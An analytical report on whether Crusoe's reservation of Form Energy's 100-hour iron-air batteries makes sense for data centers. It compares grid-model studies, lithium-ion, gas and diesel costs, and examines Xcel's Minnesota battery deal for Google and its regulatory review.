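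Market conditions probably explain part of the fall in Form's valuation, but its backlog quadrupled to 80 GWh over the same period. At the reported Google price, the backlog is worth about $2.7 billion in sales, plus up to $3.6 billion in tax credits. Investors valued the whole company, including the cash they invested, at $2.5 billion. They must have expected production costs to use up most of that income or doubted that Form would deliver all the batteries in time, and the factory's delays would justify either view.

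This makes the valuation decent evidence about Form as a business but weak evidence about its battery. A battery can work as designed and still earn its maker little if it costs too much to produce or arrives after the tax credits have shrunk. Investors would be very unlikely to have put in $750 million at any price if they suspected that the chemistry didn't work, and they may have seen test data that Form keeps from the public. But a risky investment can be worth making even if it is more likely to fail than succeed, while Crusoe needs much better odds from equipment meant to keep a data center running. T. Rowe Price also led the 2024 round, so it may have invested again partly to protect its earlier stake.

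Lenders may be warier of iron-air batteries than shareholders are. The investor who spoke to Latitude Media acknowledged that lenders might set tougher terms for unproven technology, but said this didn't apply to the Google project, which a utility will pay for. It could well apply to Crusoe, which has no captive customers to bill. If banks won't lend against the batteries, Crusoe would have to use its own money or find a utility willing to own them.

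### The postponed stock market listing

A source told Neuhauser that weakening markets would not support the valuation Form needed to list in 2026. Many other companies had also delayed listings. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Latitude Media had already reported in March that Form was expected to list in 2027, and Jaramillo said then that he had no strict timeline.

The record of earlier storage companies gives investors a reason to wait. Several, including ESS Tech and Energy Vault, went public in the early 2020s by merging with listed shell companies. By March 2026, none of them traded at its peak value. Greg Reichow, a former Tesla manufacturing executive who now invests in startups, told Latitude Media that they had listed before their businesses were growing steadily, and that public investors want a "very predictable growth curve". Form can't offer that until its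 factory has met its targets for several quarters in a row.

For Crusoe, the delay matters mainly if Form runs short of cash. The August funding makes that unlikely in the next year, but expanding production from 50 to 500 MW a year could use it up quickly, especially if early batteries cost more to make than they sell for. Form would then have to raise more money in 2027 or 2028, when Crusoe expects its first deliveries, and raising it would be harder if the factory were behind schedule.

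## What grid models say a 100-hour battery is worth

Whether $400 million is a good price for Crusoe's batteries depends on which problems they would spare the company. Cavness wants them to power Crusoe's data centers during the grid's few "crunch moments" each year, in return for more power the rest of the time.

Grid operators have started to offer this trade. According to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, by February 2026 the board of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had approved a framework that connects data centers faster if they bring new generation or accept early curtailment. Early curtailment means cutting their use of grid power when supply is short. A battery would let Crusoe accept curtailment and keep its computers running.

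### Capacity value

Planners give each power source a capacity value, the share of its rated power that they count as firm. To calculate a battery's capacity value, they simulate the grid without it through many years of weather and random breakdowns, and count how often supply falls short. They then add the battery and raise demand until shortages are as frequent as before. If a 120 MW battery lets the grid serve 108 MW of extra demand, its capacity value is 90%. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a modeling study of flexible data centers in PJM and Korea, multiplies each source's installed capacity by a rating of this kind for its class.

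A battery's capacity value depends mostly on how long shortages last. Suppose a cold spell leaves the grid unable to serve a 120 MW data center for 72 hours without a break. If each battery below spreads its energy evenly over the three days, it can supply:

| 120 MW battery | Energy | Power over 72 hours | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion, 4 hours | 480 MWh | 6.7 MW | 6% |
| Lithium-ion, 10 hours | 1,200 MWh | 16.7 MW | 14% |
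| Iron-air, 100 hours | 12,000 MWh | 120 MW | 100% |

Suppose the same cold spell causes shortages only at the morning and evening peaks, for four hours each. If the grid could spare about 70 MW to recharge the 4-hour lithium-ion battery during the eight hours between shortages, the battery could cover the full 120 MW every time and would be worth as much as the 100-hour battery.

Longer shortages are more likely in winter. Ascend Analytics' *Data Centers and Power* describes summer peaks as short and sunny, so solar farms and short-duration batteries can meet them, whereas winter peaks often last through long, cold nights with no solar power and sometimes little wind.

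The iron-air battery's 100% rating is also a best case. If the battery were only half full when the cold spell began, it could supply only 83 MW for the three days. Modules under repair would lower its output too. Nobody yet has years of operating data from a 100-hour battery, so a cautious planner might start with a rating well below 100%.

### How cheap multi-day storage has to be

Academic models support Form's target of $20 per kWh, though one comes from a team that included Form's co-founder, Yet-Ming Chiang. In that study, published in *Joule* in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked what storage would have to cost for wind and solar farms to supply power around the clock. They used 20 years of weather data for Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts and Texas, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What energy storage would have to cost for a renewable grid*. Most earlier studies had used a year or two,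 which can easily miss the worst lull in wind and sun.

Storage had to cost $10 to $20 per kWh to compete with a nuclear plant running constantly, and $5 per kWh to compete with a gas plant that runs only at peak demand. If another source could meet demand just 5% of the time, storage could compete at $150 per kWh, a price lithium-ion could plausibly reach.

This last result could be good or bad for Form, depending on when Crusoe's data centers use the grid connection they may well have. Most of the cost of an all-renewable supply comes from a few long lulls, and a data center that can draw on the grid during those lulls doesn't need Form's battery. Crusoe plans instead to use the grid when power is plentiful and the battery when it is scarce. If power is scarce for long stretches, the storage that covers them has to be very cheap.

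*The Design Space for Long-duration Energy Storage in Decarbonized Power Systems*, a 2021 study in *Nature Energy* by Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues, modeled a whole grid instead of a single wind or solar project. The model finds the cheapest mix of plants and storage that can meet demand in all 8,760 hours of a year. The researchers described storage by five numbers: the cost of charging equipment, discharging equipment and energy capacity, and the efficiency of charging and discharging. They tested 1,280 combinations of these numbers in 14 versions of the grid, with weather and demand resembling New England's or Texas's, for a total of 17,920 cases.

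The cost of energy capacity mattered most. Storage had to cost $20 per kWh or less to cut the cost of a carbon-free grid by at least 10%. To replace nuclear plants completely, it had to cost $10 or less. To replace gas plants that capture their carbon, it had to cost $1 or less, use cheap power equipment and be at least 50% efficient. Form has no prospect of meeting those conditions, so on this evidence its battery could reduce the need for other firm plants but not remove it.

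Two other results fit Form's design. When storage cost $10 per kWh or more, the best duration was generally around 100 hours. Where storage was most valuable, operators would cycle the least-used part of it fewer than 10 times a year, close to the 8 to 13 full cycles that Form expects.

#### Does Form's price meet the threshold?

The $33 per kWh reported for Google's batteries can't be compared directly with the $20 figure. Sepulveda and colleagues count energy in storage, before discharge losses, and add the cost of power equipment separately. Form's figure is for energy delivered and presumably includes the power equipment.

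A rough conversion is possible. At $33 per kWh, a 100-hour battery costs $3,300 per kilowatt of power. Suppose $600 of that pays for power equipment, a figure within the range that the study tested. If the battery's 40% efficiency splits evenly between charging and discharging, it loses 37% on the way out and has to hold 159 kWh for each 100 it delivers:

($3,300 − $600) ÷ 159 = about $17 per kWh

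The study also spreads costs over 30 years, while Form expects its batteries to last about 20. At the study's 7.1% cost of capital, the shorter life raises the annual cost by about 17%, which brings the equivalent price back to $20.

So the reported price is about at the threshold before any tax credit, which is better than it first appears. But Form's battery wouldn't necessarily cut grid costs by 10%, because the threshold assumes good enough efficiency and power equipment costs too, and 40% efficiency is low. The study also left out self-discharge and any decline with age, which would both count against a battery that sits idle most of the year. At pv magazine USA's estimate of $77 per kWh, the same conversion gives about $45 even before adjusting for the shorter life, which mostly eliminates the case for the battery.

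### Form's own modeling

Form chose 100 hours based on its own grid modeling, led by Marco Ferrara, another co-founder. Jaramillo explained the results on a Latitude Media podcast whose host works for an investor in Form. He said storage had a lot of value in the models at durations up to 10 or 12 hours, markedly less beyond that, and a lot again from about 75 to 100 hours.

He explains that short-duration batteries replace gas plants that run less than 5% of the year, in scattered hours. A 20- or 40-hour battery costs more but can't do much more, because it would still run out during a severe storm or heat wave, which often lasts three to five days. A battery that can last through the whole event can start to replace gas plants that run 30 to 70% of the time.

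Jaramillo called 100 hours and $20 per kWh "the magic combination". He acknowledged that 100 is a round number and said some grids would do better with 75 or 80 hours and others with 150 or 175.

In slides on the Massachusetts government's website, Form Energy (2025) also points to the winter storms Uri and Elliott, when gas and other thermal plants failed for days and neighboring regions had little power to export. Sepulveda and colleagues give independent support for durations of about 100 hours, but Form is the only source for the gap in value between 12 and 75 hours. That gap also suits Form, because it makes a cheaper battery of 24 or 48 hours look pointless.

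### From a whole grid to one data center

These models answer a planner's question, and Crusoe's situation differs in several ways.

The biggest difference between the study and Crusoe's situation is the carbon limit. Sepulveda and colleagues allowed only carbon-free or low-carbon plants, so their storage never competed with the ordinary gas turbines that Crusoe can and does buy. Latitude Media reported that Cavness told the Houston audience he expects the climate issue to outlast the current politics, but that expectation doesn't affect Crusoe's purchases the way a legal limit would.

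A planner also counts savings for everyone on the grid, but Crusoe receives only what someone pays it. Dharik Mallapragada, one of Sepulveda's co-authors, has said that storage owners have few ways to earn money for replacing other capacity, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Value of storage goes up with share of renewables*. If Crusoe's battery let a utility avoid building a power plant, Crusoe would benefit only through a better contract or an earlier grid connection.

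However, an earlier grid connection may be worth far more to Crusoe than any benefit in the models, which include the cost of electricity but not the cost of delay. If Crusoe paid $396 million for the batteries and spread it over 20 years at 7.1%, they would cost about $38 million a year. That would add $36 to the cost of each megawatt-hour that a 120 MW data center uses, or $22 after a 40% tax credit. An AI developer might be willing to pay that to open a year or two sooner. Grid models can't show whether the batteries would lead to an earlier connection, because that depends on the local utility and the power lines around the site.

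Crusoe would probably still want some lithium-ion batteries for daily use. Sepulveda and colleagues found that long-duration storage hardly replaced lithium-ion unless its efficiency reached about 70% and its power equipment was cheap. Li et al. (2024), in *The influence of regional geophysical resource variability*, found instead that in grids relying on wind and solar, long-duration storage could also cover short gaps, so adding a shorter-duration battery barely reduced costs. The Sepulveda result seems the better guide for iron-air, which returns 40% of the energy used to charge it.

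### How long the crunches last

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University report and the best-known study of flexible data centers, suggests that 100 hours is far more than Crusoe needs. It estimates how much new demand the American grid could take if the new customers cut back at peak times, using nine years of hourly demand from 22 regions that cover 95% of the country's peak. For each region, it takes the highest summer and winter demand on record as the limit, adds a constant new load, and counts every megawatt-hour above the limit as curtailment. It then raises the new load until curtailment reaches a chosen share of that load's annual consumption.

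The last column below applies those shares to a 120 MW data center:

| Curtailment | New load nationwide | Hours affected per year | Average event | Energy a 120 MW site gives up per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 2,600 MWh |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 5,300 MWh |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 10,500 MWh |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 52,600 MWh |

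On a single charge, Crusoe's 12,000 MWh would cover more than four years of curtailment at the lowest level, and a year even at 1%. In 88% of the affected hours, the new load could keep at least half its power, so the battery wouldn't often have to run at its full rating. Lead author Tyler Norris, who has since joined Google, said the pattern looks "relevant to short-duration lithium-ion batteries", according to Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*.

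This is the strongest evidence against buying 100 hours, but it has a serious gap. The battery's size depends on the longest event, which could be much longer than the 1.7-hour average. For example, 49 events of 1.5 hours and one of 12 hours would average 1.7 hours.

The method is also based only on demand, while many of the worst shortages start with supply. If gas wells freeze and the wind drops, a grid can run short at a level of demand it would normally meet easily. The shortage can even appear in the records as low demand, because customers in a blackout use no electricity. Norris and colleagues say they left out transmission limits and power plants' technical constraints, but they also note that planners keep reserves above the historical peak, which would make their estimates too low.

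*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) criticizes estimates of this type for relying on little more than hours ranked by demand. It uses a national energy model instead, but still calls its results upper bounds.

Other recent models also produce short periods of grid stress. In *Shift or curtail?*, most of PJM's hours of stress fall on one peak day in July or August, with the rest on other summer evenings and one December evening. But that model represents the year by a set of sample days, so it is poorly suited to finding shortages that last from one day into the next. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) simulates a site of about 1 GW. On its worst day, the main curtailment lasts an hour and a half, and the operator handles it by slowing some jobs beforehand and discharging an on-site battery.

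A Form representative told Energy-Storage.news in March 2026 that a newer Duke study, from earlier that year, had estimated power shortages for data centers under certain grid conditions, of a length that "very closely aligns" with what Form's batteries cover. But *Key Takeaways* (2026), a summary of the February 2026 report from Duke's Nicholas Institute, which produced both reports, doesn't mention multi-day shortages. Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing estimated that flexible data centers could save the electricity system $40 billion to $150 billion over a decade in most of their scenarios, and reduce the building of large new gas plants by 10 to 50%. In the mildest scenario, data centers left the grid for only the costliest 1 or 2% of peak hours, which alone avoided up to about 12 GW of new gas plants.

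That result supports Cavness's idea that a little help at the right time is worth a lot, but it doesn't show that the help has to last for days. There doesn't appear to be an independent public model of a 100-hour battery at a single data center, so Crusoe's need for such a battery remains a guess about rare events at sites it hasn't named.

### The cost at each duration

How long a shortage must last before iron-air becomes cheaper than lithium-ion depends heavily on the price of lithium-ion. At $219 per kWh, the average American price for a complete system, the break-even point was about 15 hours. A large buyer with access to cheap cells could pay much less, in which case iron-air would become the cheaper choice only in longer shortages. Complete systems cost close to $80 per kWh in China in 2025, and racks alone cost a little more than that worldwide in December 2026.

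At $80, a 120 MW lithium-ion battery would cost $960 million for 100 hours, against $396 million for iron-air at $33. For 10 hours it would cost only $96 million. The two cost the same at:

($33 × 100) ÷ $80 = about 41 hours

Lithium-ion could get cheaper still. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists lithium iron phosphate, the usual type for grid storage, at $40 to $60 per kWh, without specifying whether that covers cells or complete systems. At $60, a lithium-ion battery would cost $720 million for 100 hours and $72 million for 10. Iron-air costs less beyond these durations:

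| Lithium-ion price per kWh | Iron-air at $33 | Iron-air at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $219 | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| $80 | 41 hours | 25 hours |
| $60 | 55 hours | 33 hours |

Tax credits could shift these figures in Form's favor. If Crusoe got a 40% credit on iron-air and none on Chinese lithium-ion at $80, the crossover would fall from 41 hours to 25. But if iron-air costs $77, the crossover without credits would be 96 hours, and Form's battery would save almost nothing even at its full 100-hour duration.

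For the 72-hour cold spell, iron-air is cheaper at every price in the table. For a 10-hour shortage, lithium-ion is cheaper in every case but one. The table also leaves out some advantages of lithium-ion. Lithium-ion has a long record on the grid, and Crusoe could use it every day to save money on electricity. Crusoe could also buy four hours of lithium-ion storage now and add more later if shortages turned out to be longer, while with iron-air it has to pay for all 100 hours up front.

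### What the wasted electricity costs

At 40% efficiency, electricity from the iron-air battery costs 2.5 times the charging price. If Crusoe charged the battery at an illustrative $30 per MWh, the electricity it delivered would cost $75 per MWh, compared with about $35 from a lithium-ion battery with 85% efficiency.

If Crusoe emptied the battery three times a year, it would get 36,000 MWh and pay about $1.4 million more for electricity than with lithium-ion. That is small next to the $38 million a year the battery itself would cost.

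The battery takes 350 hours to empty and refill, so it can't do so every week, but it could discharge for 40 hours a week, or about 250,000 MWh a year. At that rate, the extra electricity would cost about $10 million each year, and the battery would waste about 374,000 MWh, more than a third of what the data center uses.

Cheap charging power would lessen this. In the grids Sepulveda and colleagues modeled, long-duration storage charges over long periods when wind and solar output exceeds demand and prices are near zero. Abilene once had so much unused wind power that prices sometimes went negative, but Cavness told the Houston audience that such opportunities are now "fewer and farther between".

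### Gas and diesel

A gas turbine can run for more than 100 hours as long as it has fuel, and its capital cost is probably lower. At $33 per kWh, a 100-hour iron-air battery costs $3,300 per kilowatt. At an illustrative $1,500 per kilowatt, a 120 MW turbine would cost $180 million, less than half as much as Crusoe's batteries.

Fuel costs barely change the comparison. If gas cost $40 per megawatt-hour generated, the fuel for 80 hours at full power would cost less than $400,000. Charging the iron-air battery for the same job would cost about $720,000 with electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour.

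The tax credit helps Form more. With 40% off, iron-air at $33 per kWh would cost $1,980 per kilowatt, still more than the turbine. At Form's target of $20 per kWh, it would cost $1,200 per kilowatt, less than the turbine. So Form could realistically beat gas on price, but only if it reaches its target and the customer gets the credit.

Emergency diesel generators may be the best choice for very rare use. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* describes a model of California's grid in which data centers supply their own power at peak times. While data centers are still a small part of demand, diesel generators are the cheapest choice in the model because they cost the least to buy, even if they are expensive to run. Where rules allow only storage, costs rise sharply if the batteries run only during rare curtailments, which is close to the use Cavness described.

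The case for batteries over gas therefore depends on factors other than cost per kilowatt. Volts' *Long duration storage can help clean* argues that gas plants are so much cheaper that long-duration storage would have no market without limits on emissions. That claim looks too strong now that buyers struggle to get turbines. Xcel told Energy-Storage.news that Form's battery offers similar benefits to a gas peaking plant without the emissions or the "current supply chain constraints" on turbines. Cavness, whose company relies on gas for now, called emissions and permitting "a huge issue". Gas can also fail in the same cold that causes a power shortage, as it did during Uri, while a charged on-site battery doesn't need a pipeline.

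Developers also have other low-carbon options. On Latitude Media's podcast, Jaramillo named carbon capture, hydrogen and long-distance transmission as Form's real competitors, all with open questions about cost or timing. Canary Media's *Want 24/7 clean power for data centers?* covers a report that promotes batteries storing energy as heat.

### Using less power

The cheapest alternative may be to do less computing for a few hours. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes tests in which operators cut a working AI cluster's power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request. In longer tests, they held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. They delayed or slowed less urgent jobs, while the most important ones ran at nearly full speed.

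Ten hours is still far short of three days, and the longer an event lasts, the less power a data center can cut. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) models a site with a 100 MW peak whose operator must keep all its promises to customers. The site could cut 7.1 MW for half an hour but only 5.2 MW for four hours, and afterward it needed time to catch up. These cuts are much smaller than those in the tests, mainly because the model treats only about 14 MW of the site's load as flexible. Whether Crusoe's cuts would be closer to those in the tests or the model depends on how much of its tenants' computing is for training AI models, which can often be delayed, and how much is for customers using them, who usually can't wait.

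Shutting down completely might still cost less than the battery. If a chip draws 1.5 kW, including cooling, and rents for $3 an hour, its computing is worth $2,000 per MWh. At Duke's lowest level of curtailment, a 120 MW site would lose about $5 million of computing a year, while the battery would cost $38 million a year. The battery would pay for itself only if it prevented more than about 157 hours of full shutdown a year, or 94 after a 40% tax credit. Two three-day shutdowns would total 144 hours, close to the higher threshold. Penalties for failing to serve customers would lower both thresholds.

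Crusoe could also cut its computing and use a lithium-ion battery. With a 40% cut, a 120 MW data center would need 72 MW, and a 10-hour battery could run it for almost 17 hours. That would cover nearly any evening peak and most winter nights. The battery would cost $96 million, about a quarter of the price of Form's, but it would run out before the end of the first day of the 72-hour cold spell.

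## What utility filings show: the Google data center in Minnesota

The closest comparison to Crusoe's 12 GWh reservation is a 300 MW, 30 GWh Form system that Xcel Energy plans to use to help supply a Google data center in Minnesota. Crusoe doesn't have to justify its battery purchases in public, but Xcel is a regulated utility that recovers its costs through customers' bills, so its agreement with Google needs approval from the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission. The commission's review has produced a lot of information about who pays if a data center leaves and very little about the battery.

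### How the deal works

Google and Xcel Energy announced the project in February 2026. The data center would be in Pine Island, a small town about 70 miles southeast of Minneapolis–St. Paul. Xcel says it will support services such as Search, YouTube and Maps. S&P Global puts its demand at 750 MW, while Utility Dive describes it as nearly 1 GW.

In *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*, Kobor (2026), Google's head of energy market innovation, lists 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and the 300 MW battery as additions to Xcel's grid. Google will also put $50 million into Capacity*Connect, an Xcel program that places smaller batteries around the grid.

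The wind and solar farms account for 1,600 MW of the 1,900 MW total that news reports often give, and the battery accounts for the other 300 MW. If the wind farms average 40% of their rated power and the solar farms 20%, together they would average 600 MW, or 80% of what a 750 MW data center uses at full load. In a long spell without wind or sun, the battery could supply 300 MW for 100 hours, and Xcel's other power plants would have to supply the remaining 450 MW.

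Xcel will install the battery and, according to the Form investor who spoke to Latitude Media, add it to its rate base. When the companies announced the deal, Xcel told Utility Dive that it had not chosen a location or decided between one large installation and several smaller ones. It did not expect to put any of the battery behind the meter at the data center. The battery, which Google will pay for, will therefore serve Xcel's whole Upper Midwest grid.

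Google will pay through a new Clean Energy Accelerator Charge. Kobor says the charge has the same structure as the Clean Transition Tariff, which Google developed with the Nevada utility NV Energy, and that it speeds up clean energy projects without shifting their cost to local customers. Xcel also has reason to want such projects because Minnesota law requires its utilities to provide 100% carbon-free power by 2040, as Latitude Media's *With Form Energy deal, Google’s Clean Transition Tariff is growing up* explains.

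Canary Media's *Gigantic Form Energy battery to power Google data center in Minnesota* reports that Form expects to start delivering the batteries in 2028. It also reports that Xcel expects the clean energy installations to come online in phases from then until 2031. Xcel's chief financial officer, Brian Van Abel, told analysts in April that the company would build the wind and solar farms first, because their tax credits expire sooner, and add the storage later.

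That order suggests Xcel can start serving Google without the battery. Crusoe hopes its batteries will help it avoid waiting for grid upgrades, so it may need them before a data center can open. A year's delay at Form's factory could be an inconvenience for Xcel and a serious problem for Crusoe.

### How Minnesota protects other customers

When a utility builds power plants and lines for one enormous customer, everyone else may have to pay for them if that customer leaves. Minnesota has several protections against this. State law requires Xcel to assign to its very large customers all the costs attributable to them. In April 2025, the commission also told Xcel to write specific protections into its terms for these customers. Xcel Energy's *Pine Island Council Workshop 12.2.25 Presentation* (2025) lists them:

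- The customer must commit to buying a certain amount of electricity.
- Xcel must recover all the extra costs of serving the customer over the life of the agreement.
- If the customer shuts down for any reason, it must still pay its remaining commitments.

The commission approved Xcel's tariff, its standard terms for very large customers, on 15 May 2026. Fresh Energy's *Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that contracts must last at least 15 years and that a customer who leaves early owes 80% of its demand charge, the part of a bill that depends on peak power rather than total energy. These customers will also form a separate rate class, which should make the cost of serving them easier to see in future rate cases.

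The fee could still leave Xcel short of the revenue it expected. Suppose a data center owes $100 million a year in demand charges and leaves after ten years. If the 80% applies to each of the remaining five years, it would pay $400 million of the $500 million Xcel had expected. Other customers could have to cover the other $100 million unless Xcel found another use for the equipment.

Xcel must also run an Incremental Cost Test before it takes on a very large customer. The test is meant to confirm that the customer will bring in more revenue than it adds in costs. Tract (2025), a data center developer, complained that Xcel's filings did not explain the calculation well enough for a customer to predict its bill. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission approved the test but, on the attorney general's recommendation, required Xcel to file clearer assumptions, supporting data and cost estimates.

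Even a transparent test depends on forecasts. If Xcel expected a customer to bring in $200 million a year in revenue and $190 million in costs, the customer would pass. If costs then came in 10% higher, the $10 million surplus would become a $9 million loss. The cost of Form's battery is one of the harder ones to forecast because the battery has a short operating record.

### The attorney general's objections

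Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, represents households and small businesses before the commission. His office said in a press release on 1 October 2026, *Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency*, that Xcel had not shown the Google agreement to be reasonable, in the public interest or consistent with the law. The office warned that other customers could face billions of dollars in costs.

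Ellison's main concern is that households and small businesses could have to pay more after Google's 15-year contract ends, according to MPR News' *Ellison* (2026). He argues that the risk would be even greater if Google left early. He wants Xcel to add evidence to the record that Google will pay all the costs of serving it.

Form says its systems will last about 20 years, five years longer than Google's contract. If Xcel recovered the battery's reported $1 billion price in equal annual amounts over 20 years, $250 million would remain unrecovered when the contract ended. If the battery started up three years into the contract, $400 million would remain. These sums leave out tax credits and Xcel's return on its investment.

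Xcel could avoid this by recovering the money from Google faster. Recovering $1 billion would take about $67 million a year over 15 years, or about $83 million a year over 12 years, instead of $50 million. The commission's 2025 requirements seem to call for this, since they make Xcel recover the extra costs during the agreement. Ellison complains that the Google agreement doesn't specifically protect other customers.

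Other customers could still get value for the leftover costs. A contract that began in 2028 would end in 2043, after Minnesota's deadline for carbon-free power, and a 300 MW battery that still worked then would be useful to everyone on the grid. If the battery had worn out early or never worked well, other customers would get poor value. Ellison's objection is therefore stronger for a new kind of battery than for a wind farm, whose useful life is much easier to predict.

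The battery's total reported price is about $1 billion, so it can't account for most of the billions. The rest presumably comes from the wind and solar farms, power lines and other plants. MPR News gave a lower range than the press release, from millions to possibly more than a billion dollars.

Ellison was running for reelection when he filed the comments, and data centers were unpopular with many voters. But his Republican opponent agreed in a debate that the attorney general should step in if a data center agreement broke the law and pushed energy costs onto households.

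Xcel disagrees with Ellison. It told MPR News that large users have to pay their own way without raising other customers' costs or making service less reliable. Xcel and Google also say that other customers will benefit from the cleaner energy. Xcel's chief executive, Bob Frenzel, told analysts that the agreement requires Google to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves it, and that Xcel plans to use similar terms in other states. These statements describe what the agreement should achieve, but they leave open Ellison's question about who pays for equipment that outlasts the contract.

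#### Which costs are Google's?

The law's effect depends heavily on which costs count as "attributable" to Google. The cost of a short power line to the data center clearly does, but the cost of a large line that also serves other customers is harder to assign. *Data Ctr TOP SECRET Xcel post* (2026), from the local advocate's blog Legalectric, argues that the commission should consider the Google agreement together with three transmission cases. One concerns the 345-kilovolt line to the data center. The other two concern much larger 765-kilovolt lines that would feed the substation supplying the data center but don't run to the site itself.

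State officials also seem to find the accounting difficult. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Notice of Objection Period* (2026) describes a request from the state's Commerce Department for $250,000 to identify, track and assign the costs and revenues of large new customers. Howland's *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases* (2026) reports that the commission's vice chair, Joseph Sullivan, who will vote on the Google agreement, worries that allocating data center costs is becoming too complex.

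Google's contracts with the Michigan utility DTE for a 1 GW data center run longer, at 20 years, but the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, testified in June that their terms were inadequate to protect other customers. *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (Michigan Attorney General's Office, 2026) says she wants regulators to do more to keep the costs away from households.

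### What remains secret

Xcel filed the Google agreement in mid-April 2026. Utilities can ask to keep parts of such filings private, including a customer's expected demand, construction costs and schedules, and special rates, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's web page *Data Centers*. The commission decides whether each request is justified. Ellison's office says Xcel redacted almost all the dollar amounts showing how the agreement could affect other customers and didn't give specific reasons for some of the redactions.

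In June, Xcel added a newly negotiated provision to the agreement and withheld the entire provision from the public. The cover letter, Xcel Energy's *Electric Service Agreement Amendment* (2026), says only that the provision changes no other terms or analysis. Xcel and Google asked the commission to show the provision only to government agencies, so Ellison's office can check it but private groups and Xcel's other customers can't.

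It is reasonable for Xcel to keep secret what it paid Form, since battery makers who knew the price might make Xcel worse offers next time. Secrecy is harder to justify for the total that households might owe, because Xcel could publish that figure without revealing the price of any one piece of equipment.

For anyone trying to judge Crusoe's deal, the biggest gaps concern the battery itself. Xcel does not appear to have published:

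- the price it will pay Form
- the efficiency, output or lifetime that Form guarantees, or what Form owes if the battery falls short
- the capacity value that Xcel gives the battery in its plans
- who pays for replacement power if the battery fails

Jaramillo told Canary Media that Xcel's staff "hold us to a very high standard". That may be true, but he represents the seller, and his statement doesn't specify the standard.

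If the Form battery fails, Xcel can run other plants or buy power because the battery will be on the wider grid, though the cost of doing so is unclear. Xcel told Energy-Storage.news that long-duration storage is "still an emerging technology" and that this project will help it evaluate how such batteries can complement gas peaking plants. Xcel is unlikely to depend on the battery alone to maintain supply, since it plans to build 3 GW of new gas generation across all its states by 2030, ten times the battery's power.

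Suppose Xcel counted the battery at 90% of its rated power, or 270 MW, but it contributed only 150 MW in a cold spell. Xcel would need another 120 MW. The law suggests that Google should pay for it, but Xcel would have to show that the shortfall was attributable to Google and not to Xcel's own choice of battery.

### Where the case stands

The commission can approve, change or reject the agreement at a public meeting, and it does not appear to have decided by early December 2026. Its website listed 8 September as the end of the comment period, but Ellison's office called its October filing "initial comments", so the commission probably extended the deadline.

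A judge halted construction of the data center in May after the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, sued over the original environmental review. The nonprofit argued that Google had not disclosed basic facts, including how much water and energy the site would use.

The parties settled in late October. Under the settlement, the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency will supervise a new environmental review, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). Construction can't proceed until the agency and the city approve a plan to limit the project's effects. Ryan Companies, which is developing the site, called this "a clear path forward" and noted that the city's earlier approvals remain in place.

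The battery doesn't have to be in Pine Island, so Xcel could keep planning it during the review. But Xcel would have little reason to hurry if Google's opening date slipped, and that could help Crusoe. If the factory's expansion runs a year late, Form can't fill both orders by the end of 2028, but it could deliver Crusoe's full 120 MW by then if Xcel waited until 2029.

A rejection would be less welcome. If Form lost its largest order, Crusoe would move up the queue, but Form would find it harder to pay for the larger factory Crusoe needs.

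### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay for all the power delivery upgrades the sites require, so that households don't have to.

The White House did not name Crusoe among the pledge's seven signatories, although Crusoe's announcement with Form used the pledge's wording. Some of Crusoe's most important customers did sign, including Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft. If those companies count leased data centers as their own, they may expect Crusoe to meet the pledge for them.

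The pledge is not binding and has no enforcement provisions. Energy-Storage.news reported that many energy experts saw it as an attempt to calm voters before the midterm elections. Jenna Ruddock pointed out in Tech Policy Press that the White House has little influence over utility regulation, which mostly happens at the state and local level.

Google would have to follow Minnesota law on costs whether or not it had signed the pledge, and Ellison can challenge the agreement under that law. A household in another state that thought a data center had broken the pledge could not use the pledge itself to get its money back.

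The wording also fits the Google deal, which includes new wind and solar farms, better than it fits Crusoe's. Crusoe would have to add generation at the same site or under another contract to do what the signatories promised.

### How much carries over to Crusoe

| | Xcel's battery for Google | Crusoe's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 MW / 30 GWh | 120 MW / 12 GWh |
| Buyer | Regulated utility | Private developer |
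| Who pays | Google, with a disputed risk to other Xcel customers | Crusoe, which may pass the cost on to tenants |
| New generation | 1,600 MW of wind and solar | None in the agreement |
| First deliveries | 2028 | 2027 |
| Location | On Xcel's grid, site not chosen when announced | Not announced |
| Public review | State regulator must approve the Google agreement | None known for the reservation |
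| Backup | Xcel's other plants and power purchases | Depends on the site |
| Price | About $1 billion reported | Not published |

Xcel's choice is good evidence that Form can persuade an experienced buyer. The utility has worked with Form for years on Sherco and its other demonstration project, and has probably seen data that the public hasn't. But Xcel takes less risk than Crusoe would, because it expects to earn a return on the battery, Google is to pay for it, and Xcel can fall back on a large fleet of other plants. The battery could be a sensible purchase for Xcel even if it were too unproven for a data center that had to rely on it.

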